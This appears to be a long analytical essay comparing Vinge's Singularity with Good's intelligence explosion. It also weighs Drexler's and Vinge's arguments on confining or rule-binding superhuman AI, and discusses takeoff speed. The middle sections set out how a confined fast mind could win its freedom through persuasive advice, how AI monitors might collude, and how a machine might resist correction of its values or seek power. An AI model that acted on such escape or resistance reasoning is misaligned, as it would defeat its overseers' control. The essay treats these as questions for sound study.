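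| What people can know beforehand | Society will change "in an unimaginable way", a remark Good doesn't develop | Very little, because minds beyond human understanding will be in charge |
| What becomes of people | They fall far behind, and may survive indefinitely or become redundant | The human era ends, and people may die out, serve as components of larger minds or become superhuman themselves |

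Of the differences between the two claims, the starting point matters least. Good's argument needs a mind that can design a better one, but that mind doesn't have to be a machine. For example, people with computer links in their brains could use them to design better links.

Still, by 1998 Vinge had moved far from Good's single machine. In a message to the Extropians list, he ranked the possibilities. The first was a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely fast transition, in a finely distributed network. The second was no Singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are merging into one huge organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member in 1982 thought this last version had happened centuries ago.

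A more important difference is what drives the process. In the same message, Vinge discussed uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. Engineers could speed up the computers, producing what he called weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", but to everyone else they would be superhuman. A thousand of them might transform medicine within a year without designing any mind better than their own. That would fit Vinge's account of progress, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion.

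The two accounts are also open to different objections. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as processors do, and objected that human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster. That objection doesn't apply to Good, who relied on machines being better designers and said nothing about how progress in general depends on speed.

Vinge didn't make rapid progress part of his definition of the Singularity. In his 1998 replies, he called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. The rapid improvement of machines was the conclusion of Good's argument.

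### One without the other

An intelligence explosion could have a predictable result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who commented on Vinge's concept in 1998, imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If that machine designed a better one with the same purpose, and the better one did the same, nobody could foresee how the later machines would make benches, but anyone who knew their purpose could predict that they would make them.

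People who now plan for an intelligence explosion assume they can foresee some of its results. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop would probably be the quickest, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. These loops are a more detailed version of Good's mechanism, and they don't depend on whether people could understand the resulting minds.

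Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems people could start working on beforehand, such as a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, or the rights of digital beings. Such a list would have little point if the future were completely unknowable. But it also includes "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated", so the paper doesn't assume everything can be foreseen.

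We can just as easily imagine an incomprehensible mind that doesn't improve itself. Suppose surgeons enhance one woman's brain, and she produces physics that works but that no one else can understand. The operation worked only because of an accident of her anatomy, and she can't find a way to repeat it or improve on it. This is a Singularity in Vinge's sense, if a small one, because a superhuman mind is making progress that people can't follow. It isn't an intelligence explosion, because she can't make a better mind.

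### Why later writers join them

In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentaries on his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the two terms interchangeably. He defines "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" as a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. This is Good's mechanism, and the definition doesn't require the result to be incomprehensible. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also presents the two terms as names for the same prediction.

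Vinge's Singularity and Good's intelligence explosion could be different events, even though anyone who expects one has a good reason to expect the other. A mind that surpassed people at everything would surpass them at designing minds, so Vinge's superhuman mind would probably start Good's explosion. The explosion would then produce minds much further above people than the first one, and these would be harder to understand.

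Treating the two claims as one also leads people to misremember what each man wrote. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces warnings of human extinction to Vinge's 1983 *Omni* essay and says the proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps improving its own design. The central passage of Vinge's essay mentions neither human extinction nor recursive self-improvement.

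The same paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. It is a point of no return for a traveller, which is how the paper explains Altman's metaphor. The horizon also limits what an outside observer can see, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses it in this sense to explain why people can't foresee what follows superintelligence. This second sense is much closer to what Vinge meant in 1983.

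### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into schools, each with a core claim and a stronger version of it:

- Accelerating Change, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so people underestimate how much is coming. In the strong version, it follows smooth curves that let forecasters date future inventions fairly precisely.
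- Event Horizon, which he associated with Vinge. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being as clever as it is, so the future is "absolutely unpredictable".
- Intelligence Explosion, which he associated with Good and himself. Minds that technology has made cleverer can use their intelligence to make themselves cleverer still. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, like a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level.

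Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds won't speed up those trends and that people can forecast what such minds will do.

He doesn't spell out the conflict between Vinge's strong claim and Good's. Good's claim that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a forecast about the world after the first superhuman mind. Anyone who accepts Vinge's strong claim, that this world is absolutely unpredictable, has to give up that forecast.

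Yudkowsky is less fair to Vinge, whom he puts in only one school, though in 1993 Vinge had also predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Yudkowsky had himself combined the ideas in 1998, when he told the Extropians list that his own concept was "recognizably an instance of Vinge's concept" and included both unknowability and positive feedback.

But the claims can be separated, even if people hold several of them at once. Good's claim is about what a superhuman designer could do. Vinge accepted it and added that people can't understand or foresee the world such minds would make. If he was wrong about that, his Singularity adds much less to what Good had already said.

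### What Vinge's critics thought people could know

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom separated three things that "singularity" might mean: superintelligence, "verticality" (extremely fast progress) and unpredictability. Good's explosion combines the first two. If both occurred but the future was still predictable, Bostrom wrote, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He thought the choice was purely verbal but wanted Vinge to make it.

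He doubted that the future would be unpredictable. If it were, he argued, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't tell which of their actions would help.

He suggested predicting what a superintelligence would do from its values. People will build it, so they can influence what it wants. It will be powerful enough to make the world fit its wishes, and it won't want to change its most basic values. Someone who knew what its builders valued could therefore predict roughly where the world was heading, though perhaps not the details. For example, they might know that a machine would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible without knowing what physical structures would do this or what it would be like to live there.

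As Bostrom recognised, this assumes that the builders make no serious mistake about the machine's values. Good made a similar assumption when he hoped for a docile machine. Bostrom's method therefore fails when people most need a prediction, which is when they have built a machine with goals they didn't intend.

Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison between people facing a superhuman mind and goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. In theories of language and computation, general systems differ sharply from restricted ones because they can express a wide range of ideas and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans are already general in this sense, so Hanson saw little reason to think that anyone would need a superhuman mind to understand, in broad terms, how one worked.

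The weakness of this argument is that "eventually" may be too late. A person with pencil and paper can work through any computer program, but at one step a second, they would need about 32 years to do the billion steps a modern computer can do in about a second. Being able to understand a superhuman mind in principle won't help much if people need to know what it will do tomorrow. Hanson could reply that people don't need to follow every step, since a general understanding of the mind's methods might rule out many surprises.

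Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could give it a high probability. Similarly, people could make some futures after the Singularity more probable than others and exclude a few entirely.

He proposed starting with physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so even a superhuman mind very probably can't send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, using only physics known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can learn about limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

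Nielsen admitted that such limits might not be very interesting. For example, people could know that a superhuman mind can't travel faster than light and still not know whether it will be kind to them. He wasn't sure how much anyone could say about its effects on politics or the economy, which are hard to forecast even in our own society.

Finney thought people might do better than that, and used insects as his example. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that often works. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom do try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without knowing what humans think. People might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter to them.

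But butterflies are cautious because natural selection eliminated the less cautious ones over many generations. People will have no such history with superhuman minds when they meet the first one, and if it is hostile, they may not get a second try. Yudkowsky complained that this part of the debate came down to "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable", and thought it would be better to argue about how a specific AI would work.

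### How much Vinge conceded

Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence seemed plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim requires an opaque wall. Vinge called this a mild form of the unknowability claim and thought it "still very credible". He noted that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that people could build even a human-level mind, whereas the critics he was now answering mostly objected to unknowability.

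Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher ones, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. His intuition still supported the strong claim, but he admitted that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, especially that they would resemble distributed computer systems. He was also becoming more sympathetic to the "more level-headed view" that a superhuman mind might be much like a person with extraordinary intuition.

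Vinge also accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could achieve. He had once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that any goal people could state and measure might be attainable after the Singularity. He liked Nielsen's suggestion that superhuman minds might leave people alone, much as people have never displaced bacteria. They might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind.

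Vinge partly answered Bostrom's worry that unpredictability would leave people with no reason to plan. He wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Speculation could matter that much only if some guesses were more likely to be right than others.

Vinge also attached a speculative essay he had written for a British science fiction convention in 1996. It says the post-human world is in a sense "beyond human knowing", but still describes it in some detail. Bacteria exchange genes across species, so a useful adaptation can survive even when the bacteria that evolved it die out. Companies compete mainly through knowledge, which often survives when a company fails. Vinge imagined superhuman minds that merged, split and shared what they knew in similar ways, so that losing a competition needn't mean death. This picture is much more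 hopeful than the one he drew from people's treatment of animals.

On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was "mostly satisfied" that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", since most thoughtful people would agree that the world of a billion years from now is hard to imagine. But he still considered Vinge's belief that such a change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI radical.

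In response to the critics, Vinge also said more about whose knowledge he meant. On 19 September he agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. On this view, the future is unknowable only to people who stay as they are. Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" on much the same grounds in 1982. Vinge still preferred it, because he doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person. He pointed out that an embryo grows into a child, but that it seems odd to describe this as the embryo moving towards a horizon.

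Vinge didn't include these concessions in his best-known paper. In the reprint with his 2003 notes, science fiction writers still face an "opaque wall across the future" and find "the unknowable" behind it.

### Predicting a mind more capable than one's own

Researchers have since given Vinge's name to a weaker claim than the one he made in 1993. "Vingean uncertainty" means becoming less sure of a program's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same conclusion about AI in general, that people are "not completely helpless" in understanding beings smarter than themselves.

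In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a short proof of part of Vinge's claim. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

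This argument shows at most that no person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, despite being a much weaker player. Yampolskiy claims only that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that they can do better than chance. His conclusion is therefore compatible with Bostrom's, because Bostrom was predicting what the world would end up like, not the steps on the way.

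Deep Blue's developers knew its goal because they had given it one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows why people can fail to work out a machine's aims or beliefs from its behaviour. For example, a gardening robot that waters the plants whenever a warning light comes on might believe that the light is a sign of dry soil, or that the light itself harms the plants unless they are wet. If an engineer switches the light on by hand above damp soil, only one of these beliefs would lead the robot to water the plants, and its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has.

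An observer may still be able to rule out some decisions, because they would be bad under every belief that fits the robot's past behaviour. This resembles Nielsen's proposal to start by excluding possibilities. But the difficulty would be just as great with a very stupid robot, so it doesn't come from the robot's intelligence. Some of what Vinge attributed to superhuman minds may therefore be true of any mind that people can observe only from outside.

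Another approach is to look for things that a superhuman mind would want whatever its final goal was. The usual candidate is power, which helps with almost anything. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this but thinks it may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, people can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superhuman mind of the kind Vinge feared might well have that chance, so people could foresee that it would try to take control even without knowing its goals.

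## Can a superhuman machine be confined or bound by rules?

Good relied on a superhuman machine's docility to keep it from trying to take control. The engineer Drexler wanted instead to limit what the machine could do. People would build rules into it or confine it, and examine its output before using it. Vinge rejected this proposal in 1993. He thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical" and that competitors would abandon the rules.

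### Drexler's precautions

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom with tiny machines he called assemblers. Some assemblers could copy themselves, so a few that got loose could multiply like germs. Drexler expected AI to design such machines at great speed. He also thought AI was dangerous in itself and might "maneuver people out of existence".

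Like Vinge, he thought nobody could stop it. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large installations, which inspectors can look for. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each of them useful, so negotiators would have no obvious place to draw a line, and inspectors can't see software. A ban on visible work would at most delay AI and let it mature in secret. Drexler concluded that people had to learn to live with these machines, and he worked out his precautions in most detail for assemblers:

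- **Limited assemblers** make only what their makers have programmed them to make, and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. If nobody programs one to make nuclear weapons, none will.
- **Sealed assembler laboratories** are thumb-sized devices with a work space no wider than a human hair. Around it are a diamond shell, layers of sensors and a charge that burns the contents if anyone breaks in. A researcher could build anything inside, however dangerous, and watch the result on a screen.

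Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre-thick wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. Only information would leave the laboratory. After a public review, limited assemblers could make the designs that seemed safe, so people would have a chance to pause between inventing something and releasing it.

Drexler expected people to argue over questions such as "Can we trust this AI system?" To review such questions, he recommended a procedure devised by the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz. The two sides list what they consider the key facts and cross-examine each other, and then a panel of technical experts writes down what is known and what isn't. Kantrowitz had tried it at Berkeley on a dispute about the Love Canal chemical dump. After several weeks of meetings, the two sides and the panel agreed on eleven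 statements.

These precautions suit assemblers much better than minds. An assembler does harm by physically escaping, so a laboratory that lets out information but not objects is safe. But information is what people would want from a superhuman mind. They would ask it for designs, plans and advice, and a diamond wall would not protect them from bad advice.

### A prisoner with time to think

Vinge argued against confinement. He asked readers to imagine being shut up at home with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that such a prisoner could, within a few years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

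Vinge introduced the millionfold difference in thinking speed with the word "say", but Drexler had argued for the same figure in the book Vinge was criticising. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals are about a million times faster. The difference in speed between synapses and electronic switches is even larger. Drexler therefore estimated that an electronic device built like a brain would think at least a million times as fast as a brain. His imagined device would be the size of a coffee mug, use fifteen megawatts of power and need three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds, it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

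A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Drexler's figure is a third of this because his engineer works a third of the day. If the masters take one minute to reply, the prisoner waits a million minutes of its own time, or about 694 days.

| Speed compared with a person | Outside time for one year of its thought | How long it waits for a one-minute reply |
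|---|---|---|
| 10 times | About five weeks | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 times | Nearly nine hours | Nearly 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | About 32 seconds | Nearly two years |

At the highest speed, an hour's conversation would last 114 years for the prisoner. If the masters held a three-week meeting of Kantrowitz's kind about the prisoner's latest suggestion, the prisoner would have more than 57,000 years to prepare the next one.

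Vinge's argument needs five premises:

1. The machine wants to be free, or wants something that freedom would help it get.
2. It has far more time to think than its keepers do.
3. The keepers act on some of what it tells them.
4. They can't reliably tell harmful advice from harmless advice.
5. Given enough time, it will find harmful advice that they accept.

The third premise explains why Vinge called confinement "intrinsically" impractical. Keepers who never act on what the machine tells them are safe from its advice, but they get no benefit from a very expensive machine. Vinge's objection would hold even if the machine could not escape, because the danger comes from using it. The objection shows at most that a confined machine can't be both safe and useful, so "impractical" is a better word here than "impossible".

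### Does the prisoner want to leave?

Vinge's first premise was that a confined machine would want to get out. He gave little argument for it beyond asking readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner. Any person locked up for years would want to get out. But people inherited their dislike of captivity from animals that had to find food and mates, and a machine, which has no such ancestors, may not share it.

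Drexler later made a similar point in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argued that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about what intelligence is like. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" adds to the confusion. In *What Does AI Want?*, he explained that an evolved creature's goals are permanent drives belonging to a self it is trying to preserve, whereas a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the situation. Today's language models stay idle until someone asks them something, and a machine like that wouldn't mind waiting two years for a reply.

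Boudry was describing existing systems, while Vinge was writing about a machine that nobody had built. The title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, states the opposing view. A system that can finish a long project has to notice obstacles and find ways around them, and from the outside this looks much like wanting something. Confinement can be one of those obstacles, so a machine could try to get around it without disliking captivity, if its job would go better unconfined.

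If a machine sitting an exam in a sealed room wanted only a high mark, and could look up the answers outside, it would have a reason to get out even if it didn't object to being confined. The first premise could therefore be true of a machine with ordinary aims, but the example doesn't show that it is true of every superhuman machine.

People could try to avoid building a machine of this kind. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of arguments about AI and human survival, discusses Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, in which advanced AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own plans and needn't seek power by default. The idea resembles the design systems in Drexler's 1986 book, where an engineer sets a goal and then chooses among the solutions the machine proposes. A service that stops after doing one job would not spend years in confinement. But the review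 also mentions pressures towards building agents. One is presumably that some customers would rather have a machine that runs the whole project than one that gives them a list of options every few minutes.

### How much the extra time is worth

The second premise is partly under the keepers' control. A computer can stop between steps without losing its place, so they could pause the machine while they read its message, and it would have no time to think however long they took. They could also run it more slowly. Drexler's figure of a million was an estimate for hardware built by assemblers, and the first superhuman machine might run on something much less exotic. At ten times human speed, the machine would get the equivalent of only ten minutes to think while its keepers spent one minute replying.

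More time to think also doesn't give a confined machine more information. A chess player with two years for every move would play superbly because everything that matters is on the board, but someone who spends two years on a one-line letter from a stranger still has only that line to go on. The machine learns about its keepers at their speed, through a link whose bandwidth they choose. But if they have given it a good library, it may already know a great deal about people in general, and that may be enough for it to escape.

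As for the fourth premise, the keepers could accept only answers they can check without trusting the machine, such as formal proofs in mathematics. Most of what people would want from a superhuman mind can't be checked this way. Nobody can check a plan for the economy line by line, and a new medicine may have an effect that appears only after ten years. The keepers would also have to give up asking the machine Good's question of how to control it.

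Drexler also suggested something Vinge didn't discuss. He noted that institutions such as courts keep other institutions in check, and he took this as a sign that AI systems could control other AI systems. A machine that thinks as fast as the confined one could examine its advice without falling years behind. The monitoring machine would then need monitoring too. Drexler's comparison with courts partly answers this worry, since a court and a government can restrain each other even if neither is wholly trustworthy. But that depends on their having different interests, and machines set to watch one another might have more in common with each other than with the people they work for.

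Vinge's argument is therefore weaker than his phrase "little doubt" implies, because there is some reply to every premise. But nearly all the replies make the machine less useful or more expensive to run. Pausing it wastes its speed, asking it only for proofs wastes most of its knowledge, and adding a second machine to watch it may double the expense. A cautious owner would get less out of the same machine than a careless one, so the case against confinement depends heavily on whether cautious owners would lose out to competitors.

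### The fast dog

Vinge used the prisoner to separate weak superhumanity, in which a mind is only faster than a human's, from strong superhumanity, in which it is better in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like, but he illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, which would take less than nine hours at a million times normal speed, would add up to a single human insight, although he thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

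The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out" after a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of years at the speed he chose. He also estimated that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after only a day or two of outside time. The discrepancy hardly affects his argument, because he thought the prisoner would need only a few years to escape, or a couple of minutes of outside time.

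If even a speeded-up person could get out, a mind better in kind presumably could too. Vinge says little more about why strong superhumanity makes confinement harder, but the dog example suggests another reason. Dogs guarding a man wouldn't understand what he was doing when he made a telephone call, however numerous, alert and quick they were. The keepers of a strongly superhuman mind might likewise watch it carry out a plan without realizing that it had one.

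Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed also gives some hope to the keepers of a weakly superhuman mind, meaning a human-level mind that runs much faster. If speed alone can't give a dog human insight, it presumably can't give a human mind insights beyond human reach. The keepers could then in principle recognise any idea the confined mind had, because a person could have had the same idea. Max More argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that people could match a single very fast human-level mind by dividing the work among a community.

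Dividing work among many people speeds up only some kinds of work. A million people can't do a year of connected thought in 32 seconds, because each step depends on the one before. But the people confining the machine only have to find the flaw in a finished proposal, not think of the proposal first, and many of them can look at once while the machine is switched off.

That defence is much less promising against a strongly superhuman mind. Hanson's argument about generality would help if he is right that people can understand almost any mind, at least in broad terms, when someone explains it in enough detail. But the confined machine might be the only one able to give its keepers that explanation.

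### Rules that make the machine worse

The alternative to confinement is to build rules into the machine. Vinge gave the example of the Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous version.

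Vinge's objection to rules differs from his objection to confinement. He accepts that strict rules might work but predicts that people won't want to use them.

Vinge mentions a deeper difficulty only in passing, when he imagines a servant that grants its owner's every safe wish and adds "whatever that means". Drexler's limited assemblers can follow simple rules because their makers can list everything the assemblers are supposed to make. A superhuman mind is valuable because it comes up with things nobody would have listed. Any rule for it therefore has to be general, such as a rule against doing harm, and the machine has to judge what counts as harm. The robots in "With Folded Hands" obeyed a rule of this sort. This difficulty would remain even if there were only one laboratory in the world, so it is a better argument against rules than the argument from competition that Vinge relied on.

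His own argument first requires that making a machine safer also makes it less capable. Suppose a laboratory leaves all material on cyberattacks out of a model's training. The model will probably do worse on a test of hacking, as intended, but it may be just as good at everything else.

Vinge, though, was talking about rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe, and those could reduce its usefulness much more. A machine that must never do harm might have to refuse any job whose effects it couldn't foresee, which would rule out much of the work people built it for.

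The argument also requires that people prefer the freer machine, which depends on who would suffer from its freedom. A bank will hire a merely good accountant who is honest over a brilliant one who steals. In the same way, a rule that stops a machine from deceiving its owner makes it a better product. Rules that protect strangers, however, can put the owner at a disadvantage. A factory that dumps its waste in the river can undercut one that cleans it up, while the harm falls on people downstream. Vinge's argument is therefore strong for rules that protect strangers but weak for rules that protect the owner. A machine that nobody can control would threaten its owner too, but an owner may still accept a small chance of disaster in return for a large and certain profit.

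Competition doesn't always lead companies to release the more dangerous machine. OpenAI had rivals, but when it announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version. It withheld the finished full model because, it said, people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

But this is a mild test of Vinge's claim, because OpenAI released the full model that November, and holding back for nine months is much easier than giving up an advantage permanently. Vinge's claim also doesn't require every competitor to be reckless. If one is, and it isn't far behind, the others' restraint may only change who builds the dangerous machine.

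Drexler had seen this problem. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and warned that if they felt they might lose the race, they "might well panic". He and Vinge agree that closely matched competitors will cut corners, but they differ over whether anyone can get far enough ahead to avoid it. Drexler thought that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal. If so, a lead of several months would be enormously valuable, but it would also give everyone else a reason to take risks to close the gap.

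He also had a plan for using the lead. If the leaders had automated engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers, they could put a million years' worth of engineering into their defences in one year. This is like Good's plan to ask the machine how to control it, and it has a similar weakness. The leaders would be relying on very powerful machines before they had the defences those machines were meant to build.

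### A machine that keeps its makers' values

In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, which is a possible answer to both arguments. He thought it was wrong to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and choose some worthier goal of its own. At most, he wrote, that is a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have a human psychology.

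A superhuman machine would keep its values because a mind judges any change to its values by the ones it already has. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them, even if he were convinced it would make him happier. If the machine's makers gave it the right values, it would not want to escape those values, so they would not need to confine it.

Bostrom's reply also helps Good. The docility clause doesn't cover later machines, but if the first machine's most basic aim is to serve people, it will try, though it may fail, to build successors that also serve them, since a disobedient successor would defeat that aim.

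The same reasoning applies to a machine whose makers got its values slightly wrong. It would also refuse the pill, and might resist any attempt to correct it. So Bostrom's exception for serious mistakes covers a lot, because a mistake that looks trivial when the makers write it down may become serious once a far more powerful mind acts on it. The makers need a way to find such mistakes while they can still fix them, and would probably want to watch the machine for a while before releasing it. Confinement is therefore still necessary under Bostrom's answer, but it is easier because it would have to work only during that observation period.

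Chalmers considered this kind of confinement in 2010, in the article that his later reply defends. He suggested that people could create advanced AI inside a simulated world and study it there before deciding whether to let it into their own. He called the singularity "leakproof" if nothing passed between the two worlds. Vinge's prisoner knows that it has masters outside and roughly what they are like, whereas a machine raised in such a simulation might come to suspect that its world was artificial but would have little to go on.

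Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof singularity was impossible, or at least pointless. Anything the makers learn from the simulated world is information that has leaked out and may influence what they do, but there is no point in building a world they learn nothing from. Vinge's argument about advice leads to much the same dilemma.

A partly leakproof world could still be useful, because the makers could watch how the machine behaved without asking it for advice or acting on its ideas. A machine that doesn't know it is being watched also has less reason to fake good behaviour. But the makers want to know how it would treat human beings, and the more carefully they hide from it, the less they can learn about that, because it has never met any.

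## Does intelligence run away, and were Good's and Vinge's dates right?

Good's "explosion" and Vinge's "runaway" both suggest that machines would improve faster and faster, which would leave very little time to watch a superhuman machine before releasing it. Whether they would speed up this way depends on how much better each machine is at design than the last one, and how much harder its design task is.

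### A test for a runaway

Suppose engineers spend ten years designing a machine that is twice as good at design as they are, and each machine then designs a successor twice as good as itself. If the job stays equally hard, each design takes half as long as the one before (10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on), so any number of them would fit within twenty years. But if each design is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the added skill, so every design takes ten years and there is no runaway.

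The table gives the length of the first five redesigns in years:

| How the job changes each time | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | All redesigns fit into 20 years |
| 1.5 times as hard | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | All redesigns fit into 40 years |
| Twice as hard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No runaway |
| Three times as hard | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 | Progress slows down |
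| Equally hard, but always with one year of tests | 10 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | Progress speeds up, then levels off at about one redesign a year |

If each designer is *g* times as good as the last and its job is *h* times as hard, each redesign takes *h*/*g* times as long as the one before. Intelligence runs away only if *h*/*g* stays below 1 and every part of the work gets faster. In the last row, each redesign includes a year of building and testing that no designer can shorten, so no redesign takes less than a year.

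Part of Good's conclusion doesn't require a runaway. If every redesign took ten years, the machines would still be about a thousand times better after a century, and human intelligence would be "left far behind", though few people would call that an explosion.

Vinge needed the stronger assumption that *h*/*g* is below 1, because in 1993 he saw no reason why progress wouldn't produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He also needed the first redesign to be short, because he imagined the world in a new era "a month or two" after the first superhuman mind. If each redesign takes half as long as the last, the first can take at most a month for the whole series to fit into two.

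### The objections of 1998

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson described an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then does it again. He pointed out that its intelligence explodes only if the task stays equally hard. He expected the task to get harder because engineers make the easiest improvements first. Similarly, students learn how to learn, but extra years of schooling eventually add less because schools teach the most valuable ideas first. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady rate.

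His best example was Moore's law. Computers had been making chip designers more capable for decades, yet chips hadn't improved any faster, because the designers' "tasks got harder". This matches the third row of the table almost exactly, and it comes from the industry where machines had helped most with designing machines.

But those computers did only part of the work of designing chips. A calculator does sums thousands of times faster than a person, but it barely shortens the time needed to do a tax return, because most of that time is spent finding receipts. Similarly, the parts of chip design that people still did by hand would have limited how quickly the whole job could be done. Moore's law is therefore good evidence about machines that help engineers, but weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

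Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. People already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and cognitive scientists haven't used it to make anyone much smarter. He thought the step might take years, decades or even centuries. This comparison underrates machines a little, because researchers can copy a program a thousand times and try a different change on each copy, which they can't do with a brain.

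More's second objection was that the world would slow a superintelligence down. It would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with institutions that move at their usual pace. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is a strong argument about the economy as a whole, but an AI company can improve its own models without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. It still has to wait for its experiments, as in the last row of the table.

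### Vinge's replies and the signs he named

Vinge said little about how fast the transition would be. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had argued that some "resistive term" always stops a process from running away. Vinge answered that some apparently immutable barriers might be misconceptions. That is true, but his answer doesn't identify which ones. He told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

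Vinge then made a case for the sceptics by imagining an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why machines never even reached the human level. The analyst's explanation is Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's conjecture that what software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. In that future, every attempt at a very large system fails, and the millennium bug is just the first famous case. If the conjecture were true, the design work would get harder much faster than the designers improved.

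Vinge suggested looking for signs of the Singularity in how engineers built their largest systems. He thought failed software projects would be weak evidence, since some would fail in any future. If engineers kept specifying every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that were more like biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

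He was largely right about the method. Engineers train today's leading AI models on huge amounts of data instead of writing out the rules, and they often have to study a finished model to find out what it can do. The change took somewhat longer than he suggested, since these models became dominant only in the 2020s.

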